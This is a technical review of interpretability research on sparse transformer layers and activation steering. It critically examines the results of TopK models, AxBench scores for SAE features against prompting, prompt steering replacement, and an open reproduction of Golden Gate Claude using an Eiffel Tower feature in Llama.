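Takahashi and colleagues trained dense and sparse models of several sizes on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. At the largest size in the main experiments, with 24 layers and a width of 2,048, perplexity (e raised to the cross-entropy loss) on held-out text was 9.33 for the dense model and 11.63 for the sparse one. The typical probability of the correct token was therefore 10.7% in the dense model and 8.6% in the sparse one.

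They describe this model's accuracy as competitive on all six benchmarks, with "differences of just a few points", but their table contradicts this. All the models below have 24 layers, and the last column gives the approximate accuracy of random guessing.

| Test | Dense, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | TopK, width 2,048 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 11.76 | 9.33 | 11.63 | |
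| WikiText perplexity | 15.99 | 11.73 | 21.98 | |
| LAMBADA (%) | 31.61 | 38.81 | 35.11 | 0 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 56.27 | 64.06 | 32.62 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 24.06 | 29.52 | 21.42 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 32.11 | 37.49 | 27.90 | 25 |
| OpenBookQA (%) | 21.80 | 25.40 | 27.80 | 25 |
| WinoGrande (%) | 48.93 | 53.20 | 52.33 | 50 |

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy falls by 31 points to near chance. Even the smallest dense model in the paper, with 8 layers and half the width, answers 50% correctly. The sparse model does about as well as the dense model on some benchmarks, including WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, but the dense model is also near chance on those two, so accuracy has little room to fall.

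The rise in validation perplexity doesn't explain the loss on ARC-Easy, because the narrower dense model has almost the same perplexity as the sparse one and scores 56%. Sparsity may do more harm on text unlike the training data, since perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, nearly doubles. Some of the reported numbers may also be wrong. In a further experiment that varies k, the accuracies for k = 128 match the dense model's to the last digit on all six benchmarks, and the accuracies for k = 8 match those for k = 64.

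*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, a later paper by Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), gives a clearer estimate of the extra training needed. They trained a 24-layer model of width 2,048 on 20 billion tokens of the same kind of text, restricting the input of each MLP to 48 active features from a large fixed set. A dense model of the same shape reached about the same loss after 3 billion tokens. Their design also computes more slowly, so they estimate that training it takes 8 to 14 times as much computing time as training an equally capable dense model.

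### Choosing a neuron by semantic entropy

To find neurons worth steering, Takahashi and colleagues looked for those with low semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures the variety of tokens that activate a neuron, and they computed it in four steps.

1. Average the neuron's activation separately for each token in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the tokens with a high average, above 70% of the 99.9th percentile of these averages.
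3. Take the embeddings of the remaining tokens, the vectors that represent them at the model's input, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Sort the pairs into 1,000 bins by similarity, giving pairs of frequent tokens more weight. Let pᵢ be the share of the weight in bin i.

The semantic entropy is then

H = −(p₁·log₂ p₁ + p₂·log₂ p₂ + …)

This measure is 0 if all the weight is in one bin and about 10 if the weight is spread evenly over all 1,000. In the 24-layer models, the layer averages were 3.0 to 3.7 for the sparse layers and 4.3 to 4.4 for the dense models. A simpler measure, based only on how widely a neuron's activity is spread over the vocabulary, was also lower for the sparse models.

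Semantic entropy measures whether the similarities between a neuron's tokens are alike, not whether they are high. Suppose a neuron responds to "job", "work" and "office", and the similarities of all three pairs fall into the bin around 0.6. Ignoring the pairing of each token with itself, the entropy is 0. It would also be 0 for a neuron that responds to "fork", "Tuesday" and "granite" if all three pairs fell into the bin around 0.02. Low semantic entropy can therefore only narrow the list of candidates. Takahashi and colleagues labelled the neurons by hand from the tokens with the highest average activation.

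In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give better evidence that TopK makes neurons interpretable. They applied TopK inside the MLPs of a five-layer model trained on children's stories, leaving 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer. A language model described each of 100 random neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on other texts. Its predictions were correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, and 50% for guessing. The two dense models separate the effect of sparsity from the effects of model quality and width, which the entropy comparison does not.

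Ordinary models may not be as hard to interpret as this contrast implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as SAEs. They also changed a model's answers by steering small sets of neurons, such as those that map a city to its state.

### An offset before the selection

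Takahashi and colleagues found the clearest effects when δ, the constant they add to the neuron at every position, was between 5 and 30.

Takahashi et al. add the offset before the TopK function, so the raised neuron must still be among the 64 largest to be kept. A layer with four neurons and k = 2 illustrates the consequences, with the offset added to the third neuron.

| Offset | Values before selection | Values after selection |
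|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.0, 2.5, 1.0, 0.4) | (3.0, 2.5, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.4) | (3.0, 2.5, 0, 0) |
| 5 | (3.0, 2.5, 6.0, 0.4) | (3.0, 0, 6.0, 0) |

An offset of 1 has no effect, because TopK still doesn't select the neuron. An offset of 5 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 6 and also displaces the second neuron, whose output drops from 2.5 to 0. The edit is therefore additive steering only up to the selection step, after which later layers may receive a change in two neurons instead of one. If the raised neuron was already selected, no other neuron is displaced.

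The neuron that drops out is the weakest of the k = 64 selected, so losing it probably has little effect on any one token. But a neuron can drop out at every position, and different neurons may drop out on different tokens. Adding the offset after the TopK selection would change only the target neuron.

### One text per neuron

For the demonstration, Takahashi and colleagues prompted the model with "Once upon a time," and sampled up to 128 tokens at temperature 0.7. At each step, they kept the 50 most probable tokens and sampled from the smallest group of those with a combined probability of 90%. Without steering, the model begins a story about two brothers. The paper prints one continuation for each of four neurons, all from layers 17 to 22, but doesn't give the offsets.

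Raising the "work" neuron produces a passage about a huge power plant and an engine driven by an engine, and the sentences soon become circular. These subjects have some connection with work, but they fit "energy" better. The table's caption describes an energy neuron at a different position, but the table has no row for it, so the sample or its label may be misplaced.

The "number" neuron gives the least readable result. The text consists of number words, colons and "from", with no sentences. This is still strong evidence that the neuron affects the output, since an unsteered model is unlikely to continue a fairy-tale opening this way. But the steering isn't useful, because the model produces number words without writing about numbers.

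The other two samples stay readable. With the "history" neuron raised, the model writes that the Romans and Greeks called people "primitive". With the "science" neuron raised, it writes about a young man from Kiev who visits some scientists. These two samples could also most easily have arisen by chance. The prompt already points to the past, and the training data consists of educational text, so an unsteered model might mention ancient peoples or scientists fairly often.

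Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the "work" sample demonstrates the neuron's causal influence on generation, but a single text cannot show how often the effect occurs. The paper gives no concept or fluency scores and no repeated samples, with or without steering. It also lacks a random-direction control, which in this model could be the same offset applied to a randomly chosen neuron. This would show whether the circular sentences come from the "work" neuron or from any disturbance of that size. The paper has no prompting baseline either. For a model that only continues text, this could be as simple as opening with "Once upon a time, in an office,".

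### Topic codes and word counts

The fairy-tale prompt comes from an earlier study that did count successes. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned existing models so that each attention head could output only a sum of eight vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook. The head's original activation serves only to select the eight codes closest to it in direction. A code is either on or off, so steering with it doesn't require choosing a strength.

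This constraint also lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7% in a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The lower figure is about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes for a topic by taking the codes active on more than half the tokens of some text and checking by hand what else activated them. They then switched these codes on at every token. The mild version replaces the least similar code in each affected head, and the strong version replaces all eight codes with copies of the topic code. The table gives the percentage of texts from the Wikipedia model that mention the topic.

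| Topic | Unsteered | One code per head replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Film | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Song | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5, which would fit 40 texts per condition. More than a quarter of the unsteered texts already count as being about film, so a single steered text about film would be weak evidence that steering worked.

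A smaller model trained on children's stories gave similar results. Steering raised the share of stories mentioning fire from 2.5% to 100%, and the share mentioning a dragon from 2.5% to 65%. The topic often didn't appear until several sentences in, where it suited the story. "Once upon a time" is a natural opening for this model, but Takahashi and colleagues used it with a model trained on educational web pages.

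The counts rely on word lists, so they have the same weaknesses as Conmy and Nanda's anger test. The list for "princess" includes "king", which would also match "looking" and "making" if the software searches for these letters anywhere in the text. That may be why 40% of unsteered stories qualified. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steered stories as often incoherent, but they did not score fluency. Their steering is also less localised than a single-neuron edit, since it switches on 4 to 18 codes at once.

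### Scoring larger interpretable models

In 2026, researchers began using language models to grade steered text from models designed to be interpretable. Mack and colleagues steered their model towards 100 simple concepts, such as religion and space, starting from 30 news openings for each concept. For comparison, they steered a dense model with an SAE. GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency.

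The highest average concept score was about 0.23 for the sparse model and 0.18 for the dense one, and the sparse model's fluency declined more slowly as the strength increased. Both scores are low, since the judge's instructions reserve 0.5 for very subtle hints. Mack and colleagues also edited many layers of the sparse model but only one layer of the dense model, because they had found that each model did better that way. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of editing more layers.

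They suggest that sparse layers remove weak disturbances caused by steering, because each layer passes on only its strongest features. If this is right, the position of the edit should matter in a TopK model as well. The "work" neuron is in the last sparse layer, so no later sparse layer can remove such disturbances.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained the largest of these models, Steerling-8B, with labels for 33,732 concepts. Each concept has its own learned direction, which the model uses to predict text, so researchers don't have to guess a label from the tokens that activate a neuron. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens within a block of 64 instead of always writing the next one. To steer it, Madsen and colleagues add a concept's direction at the masked positions, in every layer from a chosen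 one onwards.

They also adjust the strength to the concept, because the same offset can have very different effects on different concepts. If e is the concept's direction with length 1, and w(y) the vector that turns the final activation into the logit of token y, the strength is

γ = τ / (the largest value of e · w(y) over all tokens y)

With a target τ of 10, a direction that raises the logit of the token it promotes most by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 20, and one with an increase of 2 per unit gets a strength of 5. Takahashi and colleagues had no comparable rule for choosing δ.

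The test used 72 random concepts and texts of 128 tokens. An LLM judge rated concept and quality from 0 to 2, and Madsen and colleagues combined the two averages with the harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low. The prompting baseline put the concept's name and description before the prompt.

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
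| Prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steered, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before the further training, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text, and prompting did better overall. Most of the quality gap arises because prompting improved on the unsteered text, perhaps by giving the model a definite subject. Steering lowered quality by only 0.14 relative to the unsteered text.

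About a third of the concepts never became active in the model at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of injected directions in training, which left the model unable to respond to them. They therefore added short training phases with injected directions, which rewarded the model for activating the concept and for favouring words that express it. In a comparison of two otherwise identical training runs, these phases raised the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and quality from 0.989 to 1.139, with little change on ordinary benchmarks. The last row of the table comes from a longer run that also changed the data and other settings. That run has no matching score for prompting, so it doesn't show whether steering now matches prompting.

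Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use pretraining to teach a model to respond to steering. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives a description of the coming text, written in SAE features, through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. Because the description helps predict the next tokens, the model learns to follow it, and a user can later steer by changing it. In their tests, this method steered more strongly than prompting or activation edits did on comparable open models, and the model's text stayed fluent.

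## AxBench: scoring steered text for concept, instruction and fluency

Most of the steering experiments described so far covered a few concepts, and nearly every team scored texts differently, so their results can't be ranked. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a common test, AxBench, with 500 concepts for each of four places in two models. It compares SAE features and other steering vectors with fine-tuning and prompting. Prompting won by a wide margin and SAE features did poorly. Later papers report much higher scores for steering, partly because researchers improved the methods and partly because they changed the test.

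### Concepts, models and instructions

The concepts are short descriptions of SAE features. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, publishes these descriptions for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini wrote most of them. Wu and colleagues sampled descriptions for the residual stream at layers 10 and 20 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and at layers 20 and 31 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B. They used the versions of both models that Google had trained to follow instructions.

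Typical labels are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". About two thirds concern ordinary text, and the rest concern code or mathematics. Most are harder to write about than weddings or the Golden Gate Bridge.

Taking the concepts from an SAE gives SAEs one advantage, since every concept is guaranteed to have a feature. But the labels mostly describe what activates a feature. Wu and colleagues say the labels often name particular words and miss more abstract meanings, and they accept that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' poor scores.

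For methods that need examples, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers containing each concept, and the Gemma model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary answers. A full set costs less than a cent.

In the steering test, the model answers ten instructions per concept, drawn at random from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of requests for testing chat models. The instruction is usually unrelated to the concept, so the model has to both answer it and bring in the concept in at most 128 tokens.

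### Choosing the strength

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors between 0.2 and 5 for each concept and method. They multiplied each factor by the highest activity, as Templeton and colleagues did, so a factor of 2 adds 100·d if the highest activity is 50. They then picked the factor that scored best on five of the ten instructions and reported its score on the other five.

Without this split, luck would inflate the scores. Suppose all 14 factors are equally good, with a true score of 0.5, and that measuring each on five texts gives a typical error of 0.2. The best of the 14 measurements would be about 0.84 on average, but the chosen factor would score only about 0.5 on new instructions. Prompting and fine-tuning have no factor to choose, so they get one attempt at each test instruction.

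### The three judge questions and the harmonic mean

GPT-4o mini grades every answer in three separate requests, and explains its view before giving each grade.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concept in the text? | Absent | Present, but minimal or awkward | Fully and naturally included |
| Is the text related to the instruction? | Unrelated | Somewhat or indirectly related | Clearly related |
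| Is the text fluent? | Incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Almost perfect |

The instruction question covers only whether the answer is on topic, so a wrong or useless answer can still get a 2. Wu and colleagues separated the questions because a judge that gave one combined grade usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added a fluency question because a model could otherwise score well with fragments of related words.

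The overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades c, i and f for concept, instruction and fluency:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

It is 0 if any grade is 0. The table compares it with the ordinary arithmetic mean.

| Text | Grades (c, i, f) | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic and full of the concept, but unreadable | (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 1.33 |
| Fluent, with a weak link to both concept and instruction | (1, 1, 2) | 1.2 | 1.33 |
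| A good answer that mentions the concept awkwardly | (1, 2, 2) | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Mediocre in every respect | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| A good answer without the concept | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 1.33 |

The last row shows the scores an unsteered model's text normally gets. With the arithmetic mean, this text would score two thirds of the maximum without expressing the concept, more than a steered text that scored 1 on every question. The arithmetic mean would also be worse for choosing the steering strength, because the smallest factor would often score highest by leaving the answer unchanged.

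Wu and colleagues give an example that pairs the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" with a request to explain natural selection. The prompted model's output compares evolution to a master artist working on a sculpture and is graded (1, 2, 2), for a score of 1.5. With the SAE feature at a factor of 4, the output reads like a review of an event, calling natural selection "a resounding success" and praising the large number of participants.

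Scores near 2 are rare. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, split the overall scores into their parts and found that even prompted text from the 9B model averaged only 1.13 for fluency. A text with a fluency grade of 1 cannot score above 1.5 overall. Human readers might grade the texts differently.

### The methods

**Difference in means** averages the activations over all tokens of the positive examples and subtracts the average over the negative ones:

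w = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

If the average activations are (3, 1) for the positive examples and (1, 1) for the negative ones, their difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the activations. The method extends Turner and colleagues' activation addition from one pair of prompts to 72 examples on each side, but averaging cancels only accidental differences. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive answers and Gemma the negative ones, so the vector may also contain the difference between their writing styles.

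**SAE steering** adds the direction of the feature labeled with the concept. A variant, SAE-A, instead uses the feature that best separates positive examples from negative ones, whatever its label.

**Rank-1 representation finetuning**, or ReFT-r1, is Wu and colleagues' own method. "Rank-1" means that it uses a single direction w, which it learns by gradient descent. During training, the edit is

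x → x + a·w

where a is the average of the k largest values of ReLU(x · w) in the text. Training adjusts w until the positive answers become probable, so one direction has to detect the concept and also make the model write about it. A penalty on the remaining values of ReLU(x · w) discourages the direction from responding everywhere. In the steering test, the method simply adds a fixed multiple of w.

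**Fine-tuning** trains only on the positive answers. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and LoRA trains small additional matrices. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns an edit to the activations that can use several directions. AxBench groups it with fine-tuning, but it counts as steering as this report uses the term.

**Prompting** places an instruction before the request, telling the model to include the concept even where it seems out of place. GPT-4o mini writes this instruction from the concept's label. Such prompts can be long, averaging 93 tokens in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which repeats the procedure.

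### Prompting scores five times as high as SAE features

The table gives the average overall score, out of 2.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
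| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting doesn't act at a layer, so its two columns for each model differ only because of the concepts used and chance. The prompting result for the 9B model is stable across papers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* obtained 1.079, and Heyman and Vandeputte obtained 1.054.

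Most of prompting's lead comes from the larger model. On the 2B model, LoReFT matches prompting and ReFT-r1 comes close at layer 10. Prompting scores about 0.35 higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, probably because the 9B model follows instructions better, while most steering methods improve little or not at all. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 do clearly worse at the later layer of each model.

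SAE steering's average of 0.165 could come from weak steering in every text, or from 11% of the texts scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring 0. The low scores are hard to interpret because the results include neither the unsteered model nor a random direction, and some answers must contain the concept by chance. A vector that follows the largest variation among the positive activations scores 0.105, only 0.06 below the SAE features.

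The benchmark also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Difference in means reaches 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940, but the probe is one of the worst methods for steering. SAE features with their published labels reach only 0.695, which confirms that many labels fit badly. SAE-A reaches 0.917 but steers slightly worse than the labelled features, so a better match between the feature and the texts that contain the concept was not enough to improve steering.

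### Clamping did worse than addition

Wu and colleagues added the SAE direction in their main test, then repeated the test with clamping, the edit Templeton and colleagues had used. Clamping scored 0.088 on average, compared with 0.165 for addition. The difference was large on the 2B model (about 0.06 for clamping and 0.16 for addition) and smaller on the 9B model (0.12 and 0.17).

This is surprising, since the two edits should be identical wherever the feature is inactive. One possible reason is that half of the 14 strength factors for clamping were above 5, the highest factor for addition, so fewer were in the useful range.

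Another possible reason is the formula that Wu and colleagues print:

x → x + (c − z)·d, with z = e · x

Here e is the feature's encoder vector and z is the feature's value before the activation function, which would set it to zero on most tokens. If z is −20 on such a token and the target c is 30, the edit adds 50·d, while addition and ordinary clamping would both add 30·d. Even a target of 0 would add 20·d. If the experiment followed the printed formula, this could explain why very small factors affected the text much as very large ones did, which Wu and colleagues call an odd trend.

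The result is therefore only weak evidence against clamping in general. Jørgensen and Hansen also used clamping on the same 9B model, and their features scored close to LoRA. The Eiffel Tower project compares the two edits again in a Llama model.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench tested the wrong features. They give each feature one score for how it responds to the input and another for how it influences the output. For both scores, they first multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens that the direction favours most.

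The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also among these 20. For the output score, they raise the feature strongly while the model processes "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the prediction. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the score is

(1 − r/V)·p

minus the same quantity without the edit. The bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the favoured token. It takes one forward pass and no examples of the concept.

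In Gemma-2-2B, a feature at layer 8 responds to "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strength has no visible effect, and steering at high strength makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write about a girl whose hair is a mess. Features with high input scores are typically in the first half of the model, and those with high output scores are typically in the last third. Few features score high on both.

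In their first test, Arad and colleagues counted how often any of the 20 tokens appeared in steered text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes those tokens. AxBench is a better test because its judge sees the feature's label rather than those tokens. For AxBench, the researchers dropped every concept-feature pair below a minimum output score and averaged the results for the rest.

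| Minimum output score | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE features in the original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Prompting in the original AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement over the original scores as nearly threefold, but much of it already appears in their unfiltered results. Relative to those results, the strictest filter raises the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

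The unfiltered scores are higher partly because the test was different. Arad and colleagues mention differences in the sampled instructions and instability in the judge. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and steering strengths of up to 100. They averaged each grade over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, while AxBench scores each answer separately. Averaging first can raise the score but never lower it. For example, two answers with grades (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) both score 0, but their average grades are (1, 1, 2), which score 1.2.

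The filter also removes concepts from the test. If the feature for rental services has no effect on the output, the filter drops that concept instead of finding a better feature for it. In the earlier experiments across all layers, a minimum output score of 0.01 already excluded about 60% of features. The scores for prompting and LoRA still cover all 500 concepts, including any that are hard for every method. So the result supports using the output score to predict which features will steer well, but even on the selected concepts, SAE steering scores only about half as high as prompting.

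Jørgensen and Hansen, who matched features to Stack Exchange tags, also selected features partly by output score, but leaving that score out made only a modest difference. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with Neuronpedia's, possibly because plain tags like "baseball" are easier for a model to understand. Some of the gain in SAE steering may therefore come from clearer concepts. Steering's concept grade came close to prompting's, so most of the remaining gap was in how well the steered model followed instructions and how fluently it wrote.

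Large SAEs often split one concept among several features, as with the San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that selecting only the features with the best statistical scores is suboptimal, and that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well. This suggests selecting the related features too.

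### Training an edit to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte observe that a prompt also works by changing activations. They have the model write an answer with a steering prompt, then run it on the same answer with and without the prompt and subtract the unprompted activations from the prompted ones, token by token. Adding this difference to the unprompted activations at one layer would reproduce the prompted activations there, which is activation patching in the strict sense.

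The size of the difference varies greatly between tokens. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to flatter the user, it was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn either way, and very small on many other tokens. A fixed steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Their alternative, prompt steering replacement (PSR), calculates a strength for each token from its activation:

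x → x + α·ReLU(w · x + b)·v

The direction v, the vector w and the number b are learned, and α sets the overall strength. If w · x + b is 3 at a full stop and −1 in the middle of a word, the edit adds 3α·v at the full stop and nothing in the middle of the word.

They trained the edit either to make the example answers probable or to match the prompted model's activations. They also compared editing one layer with editing all layers, and token-specific strengths with a constant strength.

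| Layers edited | Training goal | 2B, constant | 2B, token-specific | 9B, constant | 9B, token-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | Probable answers | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Layer 20 | Prompted activations | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| All | Probable answers | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.827 |
| All | Prompted activations | 0.783 | 0.871 | 1.053 | 1.120 |

The best version beats prompting's scores of 0.731 and 1.075 on these two parts of AxBench. Token-specific strengths contribute less than expected from the method's design. On the 9B model, matching prompted activations instead of answers raises the constant edit's score at one layer from 0.633 to 0.903, and editing all layers raises it to 1.053. Token-specific strengths add another 0.067 when all layers are edited, but nothing at a single layer. No single-layer version reaches prompting's score on either model.

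The winning edit also uses a separate direction and strength function at every layer, rather than a single concept direction. Training it for each concept requires a steering prompt and 72 example answers, while a researcher with an SAE needs only the feature.

The advantage comes from the concept grade. On the 2B model, the best version scores 1.06 for concept versus 0.72 for prompting, but only 1.43 for instruction versus 1.76. On the 9B model, it scores 1.20 for concept versus 1.06, and 1.74 for instruction versus 1.86. Its fluency is slightly lower on both models. Someone who mainly wants the question answered might still prefer prompting. The comparison also uses the best edit strength for each concept, but doesn't test prompts that ask for the concept more or less insistently.

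Prompting still works better for some other tasks. On a test of formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing in a set number of sections, the best PSR version followed 72% of the instructions on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 86% for prompting. Combining the prompt with a single-layer PSR edit raised accuracy to 93% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, the same combination raised accuracy from 62% to 86%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

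## The Eiffel Tower Llama: an open reproduction of Golden Gate Claude

SAE features scored only 0.165 out of 2 on AxBench, yet Anthropic had needed just one feature to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into most of Claude's replies. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reconcile the two results by repeating the bridge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open 32-layer chat model from Meta. He chose the Eiffel Tower because he lives in Paris. He knew of no earlier public reproduction, and unlike Anthropic, he could report the layer, the strength and the sampling settings.

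### Finding the feature

Louapre used a published set of SAEs for this model rather than training his own. He searched the set on Neuronpedia for Eiffel Tower features and found some in every layer it covers, from 3 to 27. He chose layer 15 because researchers generally expect the middle of a model to represent abstract concepts. That layer had only one clear candidate, feature 21576.

According to its page on Neuronpedia, the feature is one of 131,072 and is active on 0.007% of tokens, or about one in 14,000. Its highest recorded activity is 4.77. The strongest activations fall on "el", the last of the three tokens Llama splits "Eiffel" into.

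The same page lists the tokens whose logits the direction raises most, including "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage". The increases are tiny, about 0.07 per unit of strength. None of the listed tokens has an obvious connection with the tower, so the direction must steer the model mainly through its effect on later layers. Filtering by the output score of Arad and colleagues, which measures whether steering promotes such tokens, might well have excluded this feature.

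### Choosing a strength relative to the activation norm

Louapre first tried the feature by hand on Neuronpedia, where visitors can steer a model in the browser. Low strengths did nothing visible and high ones produced repetitive gibberish. To find a sensible range, he compared the length of the edit with the length, or norm, of the activation it changes. He reasoned that an added vector should not overwhelm what the model has computed, so

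‖α·v‖ ≲ ‖x‖

where v is the feature's direction and α the strength. If v has length 1, α should be no larger than the typical norm of x.

He measured the norms on the opening lines of *Moby Dick*. The norm at each layer is about equal to the layer's number, so the useful strengths at layer 15 should lie between 0 and about 15. Dividing α by the layer number gives a reduced strength between 0 and 1, which makes edits at different depths easier to compare.

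Adding 8.5·v to a typical activation of length 15 at right angles to v turns the activation by about 30 degrees and lengthens it to 17.2. Adding 15·v would turn it by 45 degrees.

The rule assumes the direction has been scaled to length 1, which isn't true of all published SAEs. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a different SAE for the same layer of the same model and found direction lengths between 1.17 and 1.65 across twelve features. Multiplying those raw directions by 8.5 would give edits with lengths between 9.9 and 14. The paper calls this a silent hazard for reproducibility, because a strength copied from one SAE to another can be wrong by more than half without anyone noticing.

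### No effect, a narrow band, then repetition

Louapre varied the strength from 0 to about 14 and generated answers to 50 Alpaca-Eval instructions, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 256 tokens per answer. He graded the answers using AxBench's three questions and 0-to-2 scale, but with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge.

| Strength | Concept | Instruction and fluency | Typical text |
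|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 0 | Close to 2 | Like the unsteered model's |
| 5 to 10 | Rises | Fall abruptly | Mentions the tower in some answers |
| Above 10 | Falls again | Fall to 0 | "E E E E E" |

The change was sharpest between 7 and 9, about half the typical norm. The letter that fills the broken answers is the first piece of "Eiffel", so even these answers contain a trace of the concept. Steering without SAE features can also cause this breakdown. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered models as they wrote summaries and found that high strengths consistently caused degenerate repetition.

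The harmonic mean peaked at about 0.45, at a strength of 8.5, but the curve was very noisy. If 60% of answers score 0 and the rest average 1.1, for example, a mean over 50 answers has a typical error of about 0.08, which is large enough that a neighbouring strength might have scored highest with other prompts.

### Why the band shifts from prompt to prompt

The same steering strength also had very different effects on different prompts. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8, except perhaps a leaning towards French food. At 11 it clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower, so no single strength was right for both questions.

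Louapre doesn't explain the shift, but the softmax may partly explain it. Suppose the next word is either an ordinary word or one that leads to the tower, and each unit of strength raises the tower word's logit by 1 relative to the ordinary word's. If the tower word starts 6 logits behind, its probability is 12% at a strength of 4, 50% at 6 and 88% at 8. If it starts 9 behind, its probability is only 27% at a strength of 8 and doesn't reach 88% until 11. The probability rises sharply in both cases, but at different strengths.

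A single word can decide the answer to a question about identity. In a video transcribed as *Neurostimulation‑Style Steering of LLMs*, the unsteered answer begins "I'm a large language model" and the steered one "I'm a large metal structure", so they differ only after "large". A request for business ideas has several ordinary answers, such as an online shop, and a tower has to compete with all of them.

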